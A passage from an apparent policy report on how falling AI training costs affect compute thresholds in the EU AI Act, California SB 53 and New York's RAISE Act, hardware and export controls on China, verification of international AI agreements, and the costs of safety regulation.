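Better algorithms reduce the compute that an AI researcher needs, so the same chips can do more research, which may produce still better algorithms. Experiments on algorithms can also give results quickly, without building a factory. Tadepalli calculates when this loop would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. One condition is that each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the research that a given stock of chips can do. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the chips' research output 1.07 times, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate narrowly meets the condition,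 but at 0.45, doubling cumulative research would make the chips only 1.4 times as productive, and progress would slow down.

The loop may weaken because ideas get harder to find. Developers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Research also includes tasks that AI cannot yet do, and these could slow everything else, much as stagnant productivity makes construction expensive. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. He thinks this condition is less likely to fail, because efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations. The loop sustained itself in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

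Physical limits are a stronger objection for hardware costs. Tadepalli's model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments or training runs, either of which could stop the loop. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the unit price of computing rises with total investment, because chip supply chains take time to expand. One buyer can order a few more GPUs at the usual price, but the price would rise if worldwide orders suddenly doubled. The jump in memory prices and GPU rents in 2026 fits this assumption. If AI researchers are productive, companies will want more chips to run them, which could raise chip prices for a while.

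AI may also help design better chips, but engineers still have to test new manufacturing processes in real factories, and a new generation takes two to three years. Faster chip design also does not shorten the wait for an electrical transformer or a building permit.

Acceleration therefore seems most plausible for algorithms and least plausible for data centres and power. The price of a fixed ability could fall faster even if hardware progress slowed. For example, if algorithmic gains rose from threefold to sixfold a year while gains in chip performance per dollar dropped from 49% to 19%, the combined yearly improvement would rise from about 4.5-fold to 7-fold.

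## What happens to training-compute thresholds as costs fall?

Several laws place extra duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. These thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, but each year the same number of operations costs less and produces a more capable model.

### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

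| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **Duties above the threshold** | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
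| **Further duties above $500 million in revenue** | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report on risks from internal use | The same as California, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

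In Europe, a model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can contest this by showing that its abilities do not (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category if it is equally capable or has as much impact. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 left the 10^25 figure unchanged (European Commission, *Article 51*). Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

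The Californian and New York laws have nearly identical wording, judging by AGORA's copy of the Californian statute (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the bill text from the New York State Senate. Both aim at catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's governor signed the amended version of the state's law in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives its starting date. Both states fine only developers above the revenue limit, so a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has duties under the laws but cannot be fined for ignoring them.

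President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is a crude measure of risk but the best one available at an early stage. A developer can estimate it before training starts. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is

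operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. Companies reserve the chips for a large run well in advance, so they can usually foresee crossing the threshold. European developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it or expecting to meet it (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). By contrast, no one can test a model's abilities until it has been trained. Cloud companies can measure how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's code or data.

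Compute is related to risk through a chain of loose correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually comes with greater ability, and a more capable model can do more harm. But some abilities appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

A threshold also exempts small developers, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations, the European threshold, and $70 million at 10^26. If chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the smaller run would cost less than $3 million by the end of 2026, although the GPU shortage has raised rental prices. At that price, some start-ups could afford a run that reaches the European threshold.

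### How quickly a threshold erodes

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of a each year. A k-fold fall then takes

ln k / ln a

years. If algorithms need a third of the compute each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using fewer than 10^25 after about 2.1 years. Cost falls faster because hardware improves too. If each dollar also buys h times as much compute every year, a k-fold fall in cost takes ln k / (ln a + ln h) years. With h at 1.49, an ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about 3.1 years.

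| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years until 10^25 operations match 10^26 | Years until $1 million buys what $100 million does, if hardware improves 49% a year | The same, if hardware improves 19% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | 27 | 9.5 | 18 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 2.7-fold | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 6.3-fold | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The rates span the estimates of algorithmic efficiency discussed earlier, and Wright's law would predict 19% for hardware if growth in chip output slowed sharply. The result depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress. The 1.09-fold rate is probably too slow here because it counts only gains that do not depend on the size of the run, and runs near these thresholds are large enough to benefit from the other gains. The threefold rate comes from the cost of using models, while the training estimates averaged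 about twofold.

Two older cases fall between the twofold and threefold rows, where costs fall 3-fold and 4.5-fold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. It also cites a company's 2022 claim to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

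European lawmakers agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. At the twofold rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations then would take about 1.3 × 10^24 now, and at the threefold rate about 4 × 10^23. One company can also be far ahead of the average. Magic matched DeepSeek's model with a fiftieth of the compute, and a developer with the same advantage could use 2 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26.

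### Wider access and a higher frontier

Cheaper training helps large developers as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects, which they adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), a paper by Tucker and colleagues about training data. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. The access effect is that a given p needs a smaller i, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given i produces a higher p.

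Suppose one developer can spend $1 million on a training run and a larger one can spend $1 billion, and the cost of training a given model falls 4.5-fold a year. After about three years, the smaller developer can train a model that would have cost $100 million at the start, and the larger one can train a model that would have cost $100 billion. The smaller developer needs about 4.6 years to match what the larger one could train at the start, and by then the larger one can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion.

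Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in models from the companies that spend the most, and spread later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing those companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use the delay to prepare defences. They suggest, for instance, that the best models could find security flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. This may not work in biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defence.

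The size of the gap depends on more than the cost of compute. Leading developers widen it by raising their spending faster than others do and by keeping their best methods private. It narrows when performance approaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A leader that publishes its model's weights removes the delay, since others can use the model without training their own.

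A fixed threshold works well for the performance effect, because the most expensive new models will stay above it, but poorly for the access effect, because later models can match their abilities with too little compute to reach it.

### How many models will pass the thresholds?

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations and two had passed 10^26, according to estimates that Kumar and Manning (2025) cite in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

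| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

In their forecast, Kumar and Manning assume that AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers use 30% to 40% of it to train models they release. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models in each tenfold size range received roughly ten times as much total compute as those in the range below, so each range contained about the same number of models.

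This pattern explains why the number of models above a fixed threshold rises faster each year. Suppose developers release 15 models a year in each tenfold range of training compute, and the largest model uses ten times the threshold. About 15 new models then exceed the threshold that year. If the largest training run grows fourfold over the next year, it uses 40 times the threshold. That span covers 1.6 tenfold ranges, so about 24 new models exceed the threshold.

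The forecast may be too low because its data include only notable models and omit many smaller ones. It also doesn't count modified versions of models, which could bring more companies under the rules. But it includes models that developers offer only outside Europe and the United States, so European and US regulators could have fewer models to deal with. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

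A threshold could instead move with the largest training run, for example by staying at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, which is a manageable number for a regulator. But the compute needed for a given ability would fall even faster relative to this threshold than to a fixed one. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and algorithms need a third as much compute each year for the same ability, the compute needed to match today's best model falls 15-fold a year relative to the threshold. After about ten months, a new model could match today's best and still be below the threshold.

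### Compute that the thresholds leave out

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Developers have since found more ways to improve models' abilities without a larger training run.

One way to improve a model's performance without more training compute is to spend more compute when it answers, as reasoning models do. This compute doesn't count towards a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of possible rules for this stage, found no existing regime that attaches duties to inference compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with just under 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

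Some of that extra work counts toward the thresholds. The American laws include compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the European Act's explanatory text also mentions generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Their advice now looks dated, since reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between some recent models.

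Models distilled from larger ones are harder for a compute threshold to cover. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a large model with 100 billion parameters could generate a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller one with 2 × 10^23 operations. That is 2% of the European threshold, even if the large model took 10^26 operations to train. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended law has no such rule.

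Thresholds also depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on the totals developers report, and that a developer could split a training run to stay below a reporting limit. Uuk describes an open letter asking the EU to develop ways to check such claims.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that regulators should use a compute threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely, and then use tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. Other laws work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, though a smaller platform could also do harm.

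Using a compute threshold as a first filter addresses the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a developer can test such a model and regulators can drop any precautions it does not need. It is less useful for dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter misses. Heim and Koessler argue that developers cannot easily evade a threshold, because a model trained with the same methods and less compute is less capable. This is true of ordinary training, but distillation lets a developer cut compute with a much smaller loss of ability. The European Commission can designate smaller models, but this helps only if it learns what they can do.

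### Moving the threshold

Regulators could also adjust the threshold, but they have reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering the same abilities. Cheaper hardware and a growing number of models are reasons to raise it, to avoid overburdening small companies and regulators. Heim and Koessler add that it should rise if models above it turn out to be fairly safe. The threshold would have to fall by half to two thirds a year to track a fixed ability at the efficiency rates above, but rise about fivefold a year to keep pace with the largest models.

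The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the training-compute threshold when necessary, and mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

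California's threshold is harder to change. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### Rules based on money or tested ability

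A rule can apply to companies rather than models. New York's original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A revenue test does not weaken when algorithms improve, and it is easy to check. It also suits the performance effect, because the companies with the most money will usually reach new abilities first. But a well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it has much revenue, and a spending test would be more likely to cover it. Neither state law uses revenue alone, so a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations is exempt from both.

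"Effective compute" would adjust the number of operations for better algorithms, but researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 5 × 10^24 operations in 2026 would equal about 1.4 × 10^26 in 2023 terms, which is above both thresholds. If efficiency rose 9% a year, the same run would equal only 6.5 × 10^24, which is below both.

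Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the risk. SB 53 already combines them with compute by requiring large developers to say which levels of ability could pose a catastrophic risk and how they would respond. But developers choose those levels themselves, and a benchmark can go out of date or overstate a model's ability if its questions leak into the training data. Testing every model would also be too expensive, so regulators still need a cheap way to choose which ones to test. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users alongside the compute threshold, which would catch widely used models that took little compute to train, but only after their release.

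## Can governments control AI through chips, factories and data centres?

A compute threshold determines which rules apply to a developer, but a government that wants to stop a training run, or detect an unreported one, has to control or monitor the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is the easiest part of AI to control because large amounts of it can be detected, owners can keep others from using it, its quantity can be measured, and very few firms make it.

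### Why compute is easier to control than algorithms

Large sites are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, so it needs permits, a grid connection and a lot of cooling. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend. They counted cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. The images do not show which chips are inside, so the researchers inferred that from Huawei's sales. They estimate that the three buildings already running have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

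Whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, because two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Algorithms are harder to restrict because copying them costs almost nothing. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Chips are also easy to count, and their makers publish each chip's speed. Analysts can therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents and add them up, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does for China. This measure ignores memory and software, so two countries with equal totals may not be able to do the same amount of work.

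Chip factories are so expensive that nearly all advanced AI chips depend on two companies, TSMC and ASML. A government with influence over those companies can affect the world's supply of these chips.

Controls on AI hardware become less effective as costs fall. Sastry and colleagues write that control works best when an AI capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and large computing jobs need large data centres. AI chips are small and mass-produced, and such products usually spread widely as they get cheaper. Training the best models has remained visible because it takes tens of thousands of chips, mostly in one place. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so hardware controls are better suited to training than to use.

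Control could also do harm. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring can expose private or commercial information, and that the power to switch off other people's computers would attract hackers and governments that want to suppress dissent. They recommend exempting consumer hardware from controls. That would exclude nearly all chips, since AI data-centre chips were about 1 in 400,000 of those made in 2022.

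### Do export controls slow China down or help it learn?

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the memory and machines needed to make them. The restrictions on Nvidia's best chips help Chinese manufacturers move along the learning curve, because they gain customers, and with them volume and experience. The restrictions on lithography machines counteract this by limiting what those manufacturers can do with the experience.

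Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of 2026 output, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Chips compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| Operations per second per dollar, on 4-bit numbers | 100 billion | 340 billion |
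| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes a second | 0.2 gigabytes a second |

Huawei's output nearly doubled in a year but still provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Its newest chip is about half as fast on 8-bit numbers as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, partly because China's SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. But the two companies' chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for running models.

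The gap also shows in the data centres. Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, yet it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power capacity at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A gigawatt site with 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell racks would need about 0.7 kilowatts. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency is less of a problem.

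Supporters take these figures as evidence that the controls work. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Opponents reply that the controls push China towards self-reliance. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

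Huawei had sold about 1.5 million chips of its two main models by March 2026, so one more year at the current pace would double the total. But at the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, Huawei would need 5.5 doublings to match the speed per dollar of Nvidia's B300 through experience alone, even if Nvidia made no progress. That is about 45 times as many chips as it had sold. Nvidia could also cut its prices, since its gross margin is about 80%. And in Irwin and Klenow's data, little experience carried over from one generation of chip to the next.

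Some of Huawei's past chip volume gave China little manufacturing experience. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how the company relied on a stockpile of TSMC-made processors to get through 2024 and 2025.

Another weakness in the argument that controls have increased Huawei's output is that Huawei has been short of memory rather than customers. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest use foreign memory or a slower kind. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. Even if Nvidia had sold more chips in China in 2026, Huawei would probably have sold about as many.

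A protected market can still encourage companies to build factories, as subsidies did for solar panels. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to forecasts that Epoch AI uses. American policy is only partly responsible, because the Chinese government also wants its companies to do without American chips.

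### What DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips shows

Chinese companies may be learning fastest in software. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running models on Ascend chips has gone better. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on them. The company says the system already handles heavy customer traffic. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the company's estimate of revenue at off-peak prices, which is 117.9 yuan (about $17) per chip each hour. If a chip costs $20,000 and earned that much around the clock, it would earn back its purchase price in about seven weeks. Few chips are that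 busy, but a chip years behind Nvidia's can still be worth running.

Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei needs a leading developer to test and improve its chips, and that DeepSeek needs Huawei because it cannot buy enough compute elsewhere. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. The partnership is the strongest evidence that controls speed up learning, since DeepSeek would have had less reason to work on Huawei's chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. Other Chinese developers can now use the published code without repeating that work.

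### Comparing the two policies

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by a research firm that follows China, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, including what they rent abroad:

| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Chinese firms remote access to American compute | 5 times | 3 times |
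| Enforce strict controls on chips and remote access | 17 times | 5 times |

In both columns, strict controls leave the United States with a larger lead. If the opponents are right that China succeeds only because of strict controls, the lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. Strict controls would still produce a larger lead before then (12 times in 2027, compared with 7), but China would end the decade with a stronger chip industry. The opponents' argument is therefore more persuasive about the 2030s than about the next few years.

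Remote access matters because Chinese firms rent a lot of compute abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* estimates the amount at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A new American rule restricts such rentals, so the 2027 figure may be too high.

### What inspectors would have to count

Countries that agreed to limit AI training would want to check that others kept their word. Sastry and colleagues compare this to how international inspectors keep accounts of uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains what such accounts would need to contain for AI.

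Inspectors would start with the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could instead transmit their location. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to find and one training run can be split across several smaller sites. Public data already allow a rough count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips are.

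Inspectors would then need to know what the chips had been doing. A country could keep a record of their work and let inspectors check parts of it. To rule out a forbidden run, the inspectors would have to show that

unverified chip-hours × operations per chip-hour < agreed limit

A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If each chip runs at 30% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 94 million chip-hours, or 11% of the total. Inspectors who can account for 90% of the site's chip-hours can therefore rule out a run of that size in the remaining 10%.

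Better algorithms make that harder. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then after three years a run that produces the same ability takes 0.4% of the site's time, and inspectors have to account for more than 99.6% of that time to rule one out. They also have to watch many more sites, because each run needs fewer chips. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 43,000 H100s for 90 days, and Nvidia's output in 2026 would be enough for about 530 sites of that size. After three years, about 1,600 H100s could produce the same ability, and the same output would be enough for more than 14,000 sites. Uranium is easier to control in this respect, because the amount needed for a bomb does not fall so quickly.

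An agreement that limits only the most advanced models would avoid much of this growth. But it would let older abilities spread, as would a threshold that moves with the largest training run.

Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many agreements, even if the agreements were needed soon, provided that governments were committed to verification and allowed inspections. But most of the technical methods need years of development, and it is hard to tell what a chip is doing without seeing secret code. If countries tested each other's models, inspectors would need proof that they had received the right model.

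Export controls could make verification easier by keeping most chips in a few countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. But if the controls lead China to build a complete supply chain of its own, inspectors will have a second set of factories to monitor.

### Could safety rules make AI dearer, as some say happened to nuclear power?

Safety rules contributed to the high cost of American nuclear plants, though frequent rule changes, redesign and delay may have added more to the cost than the strictness of the rules. AI costs would rise in the same way only if AI rules had similar effects.

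Testing and paperwork cost little compared with a leading developer's budget. If a company employed 200 people on safety tests and reports at $1 million each a year, it would spend $200 million, less than 1% of the roughly $24 billion that Anthropic may now spend each year on compute for research and training. Fixed costs like these favour large firms, because the burden on a small company could be much heavier. A training run at the European threshold costs less than $3 million, so employing ten compliance staff for a year at $300,000 each would at least double the cost.

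Delays from government controls can cost developers far more than the paperwork. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. Frontier models lose market share quickly, with one marketplace showing a loss of about 7% of their share each week. If the market did not grow, a model that missed its first 18 days would lose about 17% of its lifetime revenue. If market growth kept its revenue steady for 16 months, it would lose about 4%.

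A sudden rule change during a training run could be even more expensive if the developer had to start again, which would be AI's closest equivalent to tearing out finished concrete. A large run may cost a billion dollars or more.

The cost of regulation also depends on what needs approval. Regulators license nuclear plants one by one, and crews repeat the safety work at every site. An AI developer can test a model once and then run any number of copies, so the cost of testing per customer falls as use grows, just as the design cost per chip falls as more chips are made. This advantage would shrink if every minor update needed a new approval, since developers replace their models often.

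Rules for individual data centres would be more like those for nuclear plants. Leaving a finished gigawatt site idle costs about $0.65 billion a month, so an unexpected six-month wait for a safety permit would cost about $3.9 billion, or roughly 10% of the site's construction cost.

Rules that require each model to be tested once, on a known timetable, would therefore probably add little to the cost of AI, but unpredictable shutdowns and site-by-site approval could add a lot.

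### Would higher costs be a harm or a way to buy time?

Sastry and colleagues cite critics who see higher costs as a harm. Digital technology spread quickly partly because nobody needed permission to use it, and a rule that covers only a few giant projects today could cover much of the industry as computing use grows. Higher prices would also leave fewer people able to afford AI for medicine, science or ordinary work.

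Others would accept higher costs in exchange for safety. Governments usually let companies act and make them pay for any damage afterwards. Sastry and colleagues point out that this does not work for a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, which is a reason to require precautions in advance.

Rules that only raise the cost of training AI would not delay developers for long. If the cost of training a model with a given ability keeps falling 3- to 4.5-fold a year, doubling that cost would delay a developer with a fixed budget by five and a half to eight months. A tenfold increase, like the one in American nuclear construction, would delay it by one and a half to two years. The delay would be even shorter for the leading companies, because their training compute grows about fivefold a year. If algorithmic progress also cuts the compute needed threefold a year, doubling their costs would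 delay them by about three months.

A required waiting period or pre-release test can cause a longer delay without making compute more expensive. But if only one country imposes it, developers elsewhere can catch up. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that any American slowdown needs matching restraint from China. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic shares this worry but wants tighter export controls instead, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.
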